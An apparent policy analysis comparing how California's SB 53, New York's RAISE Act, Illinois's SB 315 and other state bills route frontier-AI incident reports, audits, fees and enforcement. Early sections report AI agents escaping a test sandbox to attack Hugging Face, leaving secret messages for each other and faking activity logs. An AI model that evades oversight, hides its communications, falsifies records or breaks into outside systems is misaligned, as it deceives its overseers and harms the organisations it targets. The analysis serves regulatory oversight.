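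Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its test logs. A company representative told the August hearing that it had found three cases in which someone had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet and Anthropic's models had got into real organizations' systems. Meta disclosed a similar breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported, citing Politico, that none of these events triggered California's law.

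The Hugging Face attack injured no one and did not cause catastrophic damage, so only the clause on models that deceive their developers could have required OpenAI to report it. In July, Arnold and Llerena concluded that the attack arguably did not meet all of that clause's conditions.

Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had been deceptive, because public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the exception for tests designed to elicit such deception arguably did not apply, since OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill in a controlled environment and, as far as they knew, had not contemplated an attack on a real company. The statute's exception is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena considered the condition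 on catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, because the attack had caused little monetary harm and no injuries, which fell far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses that the law describes.

Later evidence strengthened the case for deception. In late August, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the attack. According to Mission Local's summary, the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs looks much more like deceiving a developer's monitoring than using every available means to pass a test. A reviewer would have good reason to look again, although the new evidence does not settle whether the attack demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

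Snow gave Cal OES's view before that investigation came out. At the same hearing, OpenAI's representative, John Lindsay, said he could not yet legally classify the attack because the company had not finished its own inquiry. Cal OES may well have been right, but it reached its conclusion while important facts were missing. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity incident. That is true, but it does not address whether the faked logs changed the analysis.

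It is also unclear which threshold Snow meant. In her reply, Bauer-Kahan mentioned several, including the amount of computing power and the scale of injury or damage. If the models took less than 10^26 operations to train, OpenAI would not have had to report anything the models did. This is a real possibility, since the CSIS count from May 2026 included only one OpenAI model above that level, GPT-4.5.

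Snow acknowledged that the state's information had come from voluntary public disclosure. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' own accounts were probably more helpful than anything SB 53 would have produced. But a company that discloses voluntarily can decide what to leave out. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine only events between June 26 and July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident the company had not previously disclosed.

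The internal-use summaries might have given the state an earlier warning. But a developer only has to summarize the risk assessments it has made, so the summaries might leave out irregular behavior in a test. Because they are confidential, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI sent one or what was in it.

Any other body receiving the reports would have had to apply the same definition of an incident. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, could also act whether or not the law required a report. He began investigating OpenAI after the attack and sued the company in November, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

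Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That bill defined incidents more broadly but used the same computing threshold, so his claim also depends on whether the models met that threshold.

The choice of body could have mattered more if the body could also refine the definition of a reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena recommend narrow rulemaking authority over what developers must report, because regulators will learn over time which events are informative. Cal OES does not have that authority. Snow told the committee that his office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change.

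### Sorting the reports

Someone at Cal OES must also decide which reports are urgent and who else should see them. In the Carnegie study, Scott Singer and colleagues include this triage among the early design choices that "will ground how California manages risks for years to come". They published the study in November 2026, more than ten months after the law took effect. They also want California to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

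Triage should be fairly easy under the current definition, because so few events qualify. Cal OES must review every incident report from a developer, so its main choices are how quickly to respond, whom to tell and which reports from the public to read.

A broader definition would make the job harder because staff would have to distinguish an attack like OpenAI's, in which models escaped a sandbox on their own, from cases like Anthropic's, in which someone had left a connection open. Both ended with a model inside another organization's systems, but they may reveal quite different things about the models. Arnold and Llerena suggest reserving rapid reporting for a few severe events. For others, a developer could send a simple notice first and a fuller report after dealing with the problem. This would give reviewers better information, but Cal OES would have to recognize urgent cases from a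 brief notice.

### The November 2026 recommendations

Pressure to change SB 53 grew quickly after the break-ins. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On September 18, Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES to recommend changes by November 16. He wanted advice on requiring outside safety evaluators, mandating a "kill switch" and extending incident reports to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). A kill switch requirement had been part of SB 1047, which he vetoed two years earlier.

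The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts. They included Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and regulatory design, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute. Newsom released the recommendations on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists these proposals:

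- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, which would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
- Developers would have to report more kinds of safety incident.
- Developers would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- There would be a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

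The list assigns standards and shutdown orders to "the state" without naming an agency, and it assigns no one the power to cap recursive self-improvement. SB 53 grants none of these powers, so the legislature would have to create them and decide who should hold them.

The Government Operations Agency is a plausible candidate for setting standards. The final version of SB 1047 would have had it issue safety guidance and binding audit rules, and Newsom also ordered state agencies to speed up new laws on independent verifiers and AI auditors. Under SB 53, however, the agency's only job is to host a group that plans CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

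Cal OES's experience coordinating disaster response may be a reason to give it power over emergency shutdowns, but ordering a company to turn off a model is very different from coordinating fire crews or helping a water district after a cyberattack. Officials would have to judge, perhaps within hours, whether the danger was serious enough and whether a shutdown would work. The legislature could let Cal OES recommend a shutdown and leave the order to the governor. Similarly, the July 2024 version of SB 1047 would have had a committee advise the governor on when to proclaim an AI emergency.

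To cap recursive self-improvement, a regulator would need to know what developers do with models they have not released. The internal-use summaries are the most relevant filings the state now receives, but they go to Cal OES, and the sharing rule does not cover them. If another agency received the power to impose a cap, the legislature would need to give that agency the summaries or require developers to report to it separately.

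Newsom's successor and the legislature will make these decisions. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

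## Why did New York create an office inside its financial regulator?

New York's legislators also first chose an emergency agency. The RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 sent incident reports to the attorney general and to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, the state's closest counterpart to Cal OES, and created no new office. The office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS) came out of December negotiations between Governor Kathy Hochul and the bill's sponsors, Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. None of the three seems to have said publicly who proposed the office or why it belongs in a financial regulator. The office is now called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. It has much more authority over reporting than Cal OES, but it can penalize only a few kinds of violation.

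### The bill that passed in June 2025

The June bill resembled California's vetoed SB 1047 more than SB 53. Tech Brew (2025) reported that it would have required large developers to publish safety plans and barred them from releasing models that risked mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Like SB 1047, it called the plan a "safety and security protocol." According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the requirements for a protocol overlapped with those for today's safety framework but were not identical.

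Developers would have had 72 hours to report a "safety incident", which the law firm A&O Shearman describes as any known or suspected critical harm or an increased risk of it. Examples included autonomous behavior by a model, unauthorized access to its weights and failures of the controls on it. The definition did not require an injury, so an attack like the one OpenAI's models made on Hugging Face in July 2026 would have had a much better chance of qualifying, if the models were large enough for the bill to cover.

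The bill would have sent every report directly to both the attorney general, who could have sued over it, and the emergency agency, which could have coordinated a response. The attorney general would not have had to rely on another agency to pass reports on. But the bill created no team of specialists to read them.

| | June 2025 bill | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| How it identifies large developers | Spending on computing | Computing power and annual revenue |
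| Main public documents | Safety and security protocol | Safety framework and transparency reports |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No |
| Reportable incidents | Critical harm or an increased risk of it | Mostly events that have already caused injury or catastrophic damage |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Receiving body | Attorney general and emergency agency | Office inside DFS |
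| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

### The December bargain

Hochul had until December 20, 2025, to sign or veto the bill. In the second week of December she sent back a draft that replaced the original with text almost identical to SB 53, according to people who had reviewed the draft, cited in Axios's *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill if legislators did not accept the California text, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* by the legislative tracking firm MultiState. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes an early stalemate in which the governor treated her draft as a best offer.

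Hochul publicly argued for consistency between states. She said the law would build on California's SB 53, "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", as quoted in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment for the same reason. An anonymous source in Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* objected that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor", and that Hochul's draft would turn it into a ceiling.

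The sponsors blamed industry pressure. Fox News reported that Gounardes wrote that New York could either lead on AI safety or "cave" to technology companies and venture capitalists. Bores, who was running for Congress, said his opponents also wanted Hochul to fear being targeted next. Both men had an interest in this explanation, but the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King (2025) also wrote that lobbying by technology companies and others had led the governor to soften the bill.

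The two sides settled on California's text with several changes. They kept the June bill's 72-hour reporting deadline. Developers must also describe "in detail" how they "handle" various risks, whereas California's text uses the word "approach". The sponsors considered this difference worth winning, according to City & State (2025). The sponsors gave up the ban on releasing dangerous models and the use of computing costs to decide which companies the law covers.

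Early versions of the bill set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to ChatAI's *Hochul Signs RAISE Act, Expanding State Oversight of AI Developers*. The final maximums are a tenth of those, $1 million and $3 million. The sponsors' press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), still lists the $3 million maximum for repeat violations as an increase over California's $1 million maximum.

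Legislators introduced the agreed changes on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed them as a chapter amendment on March 27. The amendment postponed the law's start until January 1, 2027, which gave the state nine months to set up an office that was not in the original bill.

### Who asked for the office, and why DFS?

Neither the June bill nor the California law that Hochul used as her model included a dedicated office, so the office probably entered the negotiations in the roughly ten days between her counterproposal and her signature. Her counterproposal may already have included one, since press accounts call it only "nearly verbatim" to the California law. Her signing statement, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), presents the office as part of the agreement and says it would "receive these reports and help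 facilitate transparency and safety".

The sponsors treated the office as a win. Gounardes told City & State that it had broader authority than California's arrangement, and cited it when he called the law the strongest in the country. The sponsors' press release lists it among the protections that go beyond California's. But Bond, Schoeneck & King writes that DFS has less authority over developers than the sponsors had hoped, which suggests that the sponsors had argued for a stronger regulator.

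But Hochul had her own plans for a technology regulator. In her State of the State address on January 13, 2026, less than four weeks after signing the bill, she proposed DIGIT as a "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance". The National Law Review reported that it would coordinate policy on subjects including social media, algorithmic pricing and AI chatbots, but found few details about its structure or authority. DIGIT later became the name of the office that runs the RAISE Act. My best guess is that the sponsors pressed for a regulator with more authority than Cal OES, and that Hochul agreed readily because the office fitted her plans and would answer to her.

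The reasons for choosing DFS in particular are harder to establish, but the department had some practical advantages. Its superintendent, unlike the attorney general, answers to the governor. DFS already charges companies for the cost of supervising them, so a fee-funded office was a familiar arrangement. It also has experience with cybersecurity rules, virtual currency, and confidential filings.

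The obvious drawback is that frontier AI has little to do with finance. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the act extends DFS's authority to large AI developers outside financial services. The industry does not seem to have been very worried by this. Tech:NYC (2026) called the proposal for DIGIT "forward-thinking", whereas critics of SB 1047 had complained about the overhead of a new division.

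### What the office can do

New York's chapter amendment defines the office in one sentence and doesn't require a board, particular expertise or a minimum number of staff. SB 1047 reserved board seats for particular kinds of expert, but New York leaves such choices to the DFS superintendent.

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, or has owned that much in the previous five years. A publicly traded company only has to name owners of 50 percent or more, and many have no such owner. Developers must renew the statement early if a model changes owners or the information changes materially.

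The arrangement is closer to business registration than to licensing. The statute gives the office no grounds for rejecting a complete and accurate statement, and none of the items required in the statement concern whether a model is safe. The office mainly learns from registration which companies consider themselves covered and whom to call. California has no equivalent, so Cal OES has to work out which developers should be sending it summaries.

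The fees are a more important difference from California. DFS must charge large frontier developers the full cost of administering the act, including indirect costs, in "pro rata shares". The statute does not define those shares, so DFS could presumably divide the cost equally or by some measure of size. It also sets no maximum. If the office cost $5 million to $10 million a year, which is what California had expected to spend on the Frontier Model Division and its board, two companies owing equal shares would each pay $2.5 million to $5 million a year. Two is a realistic number because the CSIS count of May 2026 included models from only xAI and OpenAI, although the act also covers any company that has started training a large enough model.

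Fees on AI developers partly protect DIGIT from state budget cuts, but they cover only the cost of administering the RAISE Act. Hochul also wants the office to work on social media and algorithmic pricing, which will need other money. If that money falls short, the same small staff may have to do both jobs.

Rulemaking is where DIGIT differs most from Cal OES. Besides writing regulations to implement the act, DIGIT may "consider" additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The statute gives several examples:

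- information about what happened after a critical safety incident;
- plans and protocols for sharing information;
- safety frameworks sent directly to the office.

These powers could fix some of the problems California ran into. For example, New York's statute, like California's, makes amended reports optional, but DIGIT could write a rule requiring a follow-up.

It is less clear whether DIGIT could require reports of incidents like the summer's break-ins. New York's definition of a critical safety incident matches California's, and DIGIT cannot change a statutory definition by regulation. DIGIT could instead use the clause about additional reporting to create a separate duty to report less serious events. A developer might object that the clause lets DIGIT require more information about covered incidents but not reports of a new category of incident, or that a power to "consider" requirements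 is not a power to impose them. I think DIGIT would have the better argument, because the clause appears under the heading of rulemaking authority and its list of examples is expressly incomplete, but a court would have to settle it.

The 72 hours for reporting an incident start when a developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The developer therefore cannot wait to report until it finishes an internal investigation. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that a developer that alerts the police or another authority to an imminent danger must still report to DIGIT.

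New York also closed a gap in California's rule on federal standards. It requires a developer that follows a designated federal standard to send DIGIT a copy of each incident report when it files the report with federal officials.

The office also has more control over internal-use summaries. It must agree before a developer departs from the quarterly schedule, whereas California requires only written notice. DIGIT may send other government bodies the summaries as well as incident reports, and it must consider sending both to the attorney general. The clause exempting the summaries from public records requests appears to cite the wrong section. It refers to the section on public documents, but the duty to submit summaries is in the section on reporting. Someone requesting the summaries could try to exploit the error, though the drafters clearly meant to exempt them.

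From January 1, 2028, DIGIT must publish an annual report that gives anonymized information about the incidents it has reviewed and includes any recommended changes to the law. Unlike in California, the office that recommends changes will have read the incident reports.

The statute gives DIGIT no express power to inspect a developer's systems or demand its records. Each large developer must name a person to receive the office's inquiries, but the section does not require that person to answer them. DFS has strong investigative powers over banks and insurers, but the RAISE Act is in the General Business Law and does not extend those powers to AI developers.

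### Which violations each body can penalize

Summaries of the law disagree about who enforces it. According to the sponsors' press release, the new office will enforce the law, and Morrison Foerster describes the office as overseeing "implementation and enforcement". Davis Polk writes that the office will enforce "certain provisions", a narrower description that the statute supports.

| Violation | DIGIT, after notice and a hearing | Attorney general, in court |
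|---|---|---|
| Failing to file a disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Giving false information in a disclosure statement | $1,000 a day until corrected | Probably the same maximums, if the error makes the document noncompliant |
| Failing to pay the assessment | The amount owed | No penalty listed |
| Failing to report an incident | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
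| Failing to publish a required document or send an internal-use summary | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Breaking its own safety framework | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

DIGIT can therefore penalize a company that refuses to register, but not one that registers and then conceals an incident. Penalties overlap on disclosure statements because these are also documents that developers must send to the state, and the act allows DIGIT's penalty in addition to any other. The daily penalty is small for companies of this size. A developer would owe DIGIT $1 million only after 1,000 days unregistered.

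The penalty for not paying the assessment is weaker still. DIGIT can collect an amount equal to what the developer owes, with no daily charge, so a developer that delays risks little more than eventually having to pay. The developer is also barred from operating a frontier model in the state until it pays, but the act does not specify how the ban would be enforced.

The act lists no penalty for a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident or publish a transparency report. It also gives DIGIT no penalty to impose on developers that break its regulations. If a regulation required developers to send a new document, the attorney general could probably treat it as a document required "under this article" and sue a developer that failed to send it, but DIGIT could only refer the case.

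### Preparing for January 2027

DIGIT was slow to hire. Hochul announced its first full-time employee on September 21, 2026, almost six months after she signed the chapter amendment and just over three months before the law takes effect. Marc Gilman will be deputy director and oversee the act's rollout, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). He was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham Law School. The office apparently had no full-time director when he was hired.

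The fees may partly explain the delay. Developers owe nothing until the law takes effect, so DFS presumably had to find the money for early hires elsewhere.

Gilman's background suits the first months of work, when DIGIT will register companies, write procedures and explain deadlines. It is weaker evidence that the office will be able to judge a developer's risk assessments. New York plans to get some of the expertise for that from the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which Hochul launched on November 10 at the State University of New York's Binghamton campus. The center will test frontier AI systems independently and train safety experts, according to *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026). *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026) reports that the center will also help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks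 and is backed by $55 million in donations and capital funding.

Developers publish their safety frameworks, so the center can read all but any redacted parts. The statute lets DIGIT share confidential filings with "other governmental entities", which might include a center at a public university. But much of the center's money comes from private donors, and developers may object to the center receiving details of unreleased models.

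Registration opened the day Hochul launched the center, and large frontier developers have until January 1, 2027, to file. Chip Dispatch reported that a state spokesperson would not specify what the state would do about companies that failed to register. DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any regulations by then, so it is unclear how it will divide its costs and whether it will ask for more than the statute's minimum.

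A week later, on November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI team of her own. The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). It will also supply technical expertise to investigators elsewhere in James's office and draft policy proposals. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will run the unit and that hiring had already begun.

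The ASSET Unit gives New York a specialist AI team in the office that can sue, which the final version of SB 1047 did not provide. The unit will not give AI developers its full attention, because it will also enforce laws on chatbots that talk to suicidal users, chatbot features that may harm children, and intimate images distributed without consent. These cases have identifiable victims and may well arise much more often than incident reports from frontier developers.

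The unit will also depend on DIGIT for most of its confidential evidence, because developers no longer report incidents to the attorney general directly. DIGIT must consider passing reports on but may decide not to. James has at least one other source. In September, her office publicized a portal for technology workers who want to report dangerous and possibly illegal AI development, according to Spangler. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision, so the portal could be her office's main way to learn of an incident that a developer had hidden from DIGIT.

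### A proposal to share reports between states

Putting the office in DFS may also make it easier for New York to share confidential AI safety reports with other states, an advantage that nobody seems to have mentioned during the negotiations. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange these reports through a platform that financial regulators already have. A secure channel is difficult to build from scratch, and most states have no agency that receives such reports.

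The proposal is mainly about models that companies use only internally. Narayan argues that some of the most serious risks may appear before a model is released, because developers often run more advanced models inside the company, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The leading example is the attack on Hugging Face, in which most of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model. Officials in a state without a frontier AI law would have had no filing to consult about that model, even if the target had been a hospital or utility in their state.

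The RAISE Act seems to allow this kind of sharing. DIGIT may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", a phrase not limited to New York or the federal government. It may weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before doing so, but unlike California's statute, the RAISE Act does not require this.

Confidentiality is the main legal difficulty in sharing reports with other states. The act exempts the reports it covers from New York's public records law but cannot exempt them from another state's, so an official in a state with no frontier AI law might have to release a report that is exempt in New York. DIGIT could ask for a confidentiality agreement first, though such an agreement may not override a state's disclosure law. Sharing would also create more copies of sensitive material, and a summary of an unreleased model's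 weaknesses would be useful to an attacker.

California and Illinois send their AI reports to emergency agencies, which would not normally use a system for financial regulators. Someone would have to give them access or route the reports through another department. California also might not be able to send much back. Cal OES may share incident reports with appropriate state agencies, but that probably does not include agencies in other states. New York could start sharing on its own, but a two-way exchange would probably require California to amend SB 53.

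## What did Illinois and other states choose?

Illinois's SB 315 gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to both IEMA-OHS, the state's emergency management agency, and the attorney general. The attorney general, who can sue, therefore does not have to wait for another agency to pass the report on. Unlike California's and New York's laws, SB 315 also requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Bills in Massachusetts and Minnesota would have developers report to the attorney general alone, and a Michigan bill would not require them to send incident reports to any state body. None of these three bills has become law.

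### How Illinois ended up with two recipients

State Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) in February. The bill seems to have replaced each body in California's SB 53 with its closest Illinois counterpart, including Cal OES with IEMA-OHS and CalCompute with ILCompute. This is probably how an emergency agency entered the Illinois debate.

Two House bills in the Illinois General Assembly relied on the attorney general instead. *HB4799* (2026) was otherwise almost the same as SB 3312. *HB4705* (2026), sponsored by Representative Daniel Didech, also covered chatbots and would have required child protection plans. According to Moore's *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (2026), Anthropic supported Didech's bill and Edly-Allen sponsored a Senate version.

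OpenAI backed a different bill, SB 3444, on responsibility for AI catastrophes (Munis, 2026). Its text would have let a developer with a suitable safety protocol meet one requirement by agreeing to follow European Union safety rules or by signing an agreement with a federal agency. That would have left part of the oversight to a regulator outside Illinois.

In May, Edly-Allen began supporting SB 315, which both companies also endorsed. She told Moore that "recommendations and red lines" in the negotiations had led her to switch, but it is unclear from the article who drew them. The first version of SB 315 to address AI, dated May 11, already required incident reports to go to both IEMA-OHS and the attorney general. This combined the recipients from the earlier Senate and House bills, though the negotiators may not have thought of it as a compromise.

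### How the two bodies share the work

IEMA-OHS runs the reporting channel in consultation with the attorney general. Both must review developers' incident reports, and either may forward them to other parts of government, as in California.

Internal-use summaries go only to IEMA-OHS. The Illinois General Assembly nevertheless ordered both the agency and the attorney general to restrict access to reports about internal use, which suggests that the drafters expected the attorney general to see some of them. The law has no procedure for sharing these reports with the attorney general, and its forwarding clause covers only incident reports.

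IEMA-OHS must also publish a yearly report with anonymized information about incidents and any changes to the law it recommends. The first is due by January 1, 2029, two years after developers must start reporting incidents. SB 3312 would have left advice on definitions to the technology department, which would not have received developers' reports.

IEMA-OHS has no general power to write regulations, but it decides the form of the disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the Agency". The agency might use that phrase to ask for more than the ownership and contact details listed in the statute, though a developer could argue that the list is complete.

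IEMA-OHS can also designate a federal standard that developers may follow instead of the state's. California allows this only for incident reporting, but in Illinois a developer that follows the federal standard counts as complying with the whole act, to the extent that it meets the standard. A designation could therefore replace much more of the state's oversight in Illinois. Legislators limited this risk by requiring the federal standard to include comparable outside audits, which Davis Wright Tremaine notes is a new condition. The voluntary federal review of new models that President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026 would probably not qualify.

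Large frontier developers share the cost of administering the law proportionally, as in New York. IEMA-OHS estimates the cost for the year and can add any deficit from earlier years. The fees go to IEMA-OHS, and the statute directs none of the money to the attorney general, who must review the same incident reports. Civil penalties go into a separate fund connected with the attorney general's settlements and court orders.

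Only the attorney general can sue for those penalties, including when a developer fails to hire an auditor. Like New York's DIGIT, IEMA-OHS has narrow powers to penalize registration failures and collect unpaid fees.

The law contains a drafting mistake much like New York's. It exempts whistleblower reports from public records requests but cites a section that has nothing to do with whistleblowers. The intention is clear, but the error could give someone requesting the reports an argument for disclosure.

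### What the auditors will check

The audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models.

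The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including full versions of documents it published with redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to IEMA-OHS and the attorney general.

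The audit covers compliance with the section of the law on safety frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. Incident reporting is in another section, so an auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every incident. An auditor might still discover an unreported incident, because the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

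An audit also would not establish that a model is safe. The auditor must determine whether the developer covered the ten required subjects and followed its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could pass by following it.

Illinois assigned no state body to accredit auditors or write auditing standards. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, reports that Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the state would have private firms make "highly subjective determinations" without established standards or certifications. The final version of SB 1047 would have partly answered this objection by having California's Government Operations Agency write binding audit rules.

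Didech, who became SB 315's House sponsor, was more confident. Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* quotes him as saying that a growing number of small specialist firms, as well as large international accounting firms, could do the work. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few qualified candidates at first. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence. Developers have until 2028 to find an auditor, but the law gives IEMA-OHS no formal role in deciding whether that auditor is good enough.

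### What changed before the votes

Schweikert reported that legislators amended the bill after recommendations and requests from the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a nonprofit that advocates AI regulation. He did not say who asked for which change. The May 11 draft and the final law differ on several points that affect the regulators.

| | May 11 draft | Final law |
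|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor's qualifications | None listed | Relevant experience and financial independence |
| What the audit must identify | Any noncompliance found | Material deviations |
| Redactions in the audit report that officials can request | Only those federal law requires | Also trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security |
| Disclosure statements and fees | No | Yes |
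| How IEMA-OHS accepts a federal standard | By adopting a rule | By posting it on its website |
| What following a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Any part of the act, if the standard also requires audits |
| First yearly report on incidents | January 2028 | January 2029 |

The auditor qualifications respond to a complaint by the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, who told a committee on May 13 that he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbor from serving as an auditor. The other changes are harder to trace. The emergency agency had an obvious reason to want fees, as developers did to want more redactions, but these motives are not evidence of who asked for the changes.

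The change in redactions matters most for the state's ability to review an audit. Under the May 11 draft, officials could have requested a nearly complete report. The final law lets the developer withhold the same kinds of information from officials as from the public. Legislators exempted unredacted audit reports that officials hold from public records requests, but the act gives officials no right to demand them.

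Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, objected that the audits would be expensive for startups, but the law requires them only of companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His other objection, that Illinois was departing from the plan to have three states follow the same framework, is fairer.

These objections did not seriously threaten the bill. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

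### Michigan: no required recipient

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025), which Representative Sarah Lightner introduced in June, would require a developer's safety protocol to explain when the company will report an incident and to whom. The bill does not require developers to report incidents to the state, so each developer would in effect choose who receives its reports, and could choose a private organization.

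The bill would instead have large developers publish a transparency report at least every 90 days and hire an outside auditor every year. A developer counts as large if it spent at least $100 million on computing power for its models in the previous 12 months and at least $5 million on a single model.

Michigan's attorney general would enforce the bill and could inspect the full version of any redacted document on request, including the audit report. This would give the office better access to audits than the Illinois law provides, although it would receive no reports automatically. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation, or ask a court to stop activities that posed an imminent critical risk. The bill does not create a fund or charge developers fees for this work.

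The House first sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists no action after the bill's referral to the Committee on Regulatory Reform on September 18, 2025.

### Massachusetts: the attorney general does almost everything

State Senator Barry Finegold's proposal, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), or S. 2630, copies most of SB 53 but gives the attorney general the work that California divides among three bodies. The attorney general would:

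- receive and review incident reports, which developers would have to file within 15 days;
- receive the internal-use summaries;
- designate equivalent federal standards by regulation;
- recommend changes to the definitions each year;
- sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Under this arrangement, agencies would not have to pass reports to each other, since the office advising on definitions and bringing cases would already have them. The bill adds little technical help. The attorney general would consult MassCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, about the definitions, but the first recommendations would be due by January 1, 2027, the same deadline as the first plan for creating the cluster. The bill includes a fund for AI businesses and research but no fees to pay for the attorney general's new duties.

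A legislative committee reported S. 2630 favorably in October 2025. In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate added frontier AI provisions sponsored by Finegold to a $575.4 million economic development package and approved the package on July 24, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

The Massachusetts Senate's provisions would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). These tests would check safety more directly than the Illinois audit, which tests compliance. OpenAI warned that the proposal could cause confusion (Ryan 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*).

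The House version of the package has no frontier AI provisions. Six negotiators, including Finegold, began trying to reconcile the two versions on July 30 and had not finished by December 3. The package expires unless both chambers approve a final text by January 5, 2027.

### Minnesota: reports to the attorney general and private lawsuits

Minnesota's House File 4532 (2026) would also require reports to the attorney general. It would let people harmed by AI sue for damages, according to the bill-tracking site track.mn, whereas SB 315 expressly creates no private right to sue.

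### The bills side by side

The attorney general is the main enforcer in every proposal below with clear enforcement provisions. The bills differ much more on who receives the reports. All three enacted laws send them to an agency whose head the governor appoints, and only Illinois also sends them directly to the attorney general. Five proposals name the attorney general as the only recipient of incident reports, and none of them has become law.

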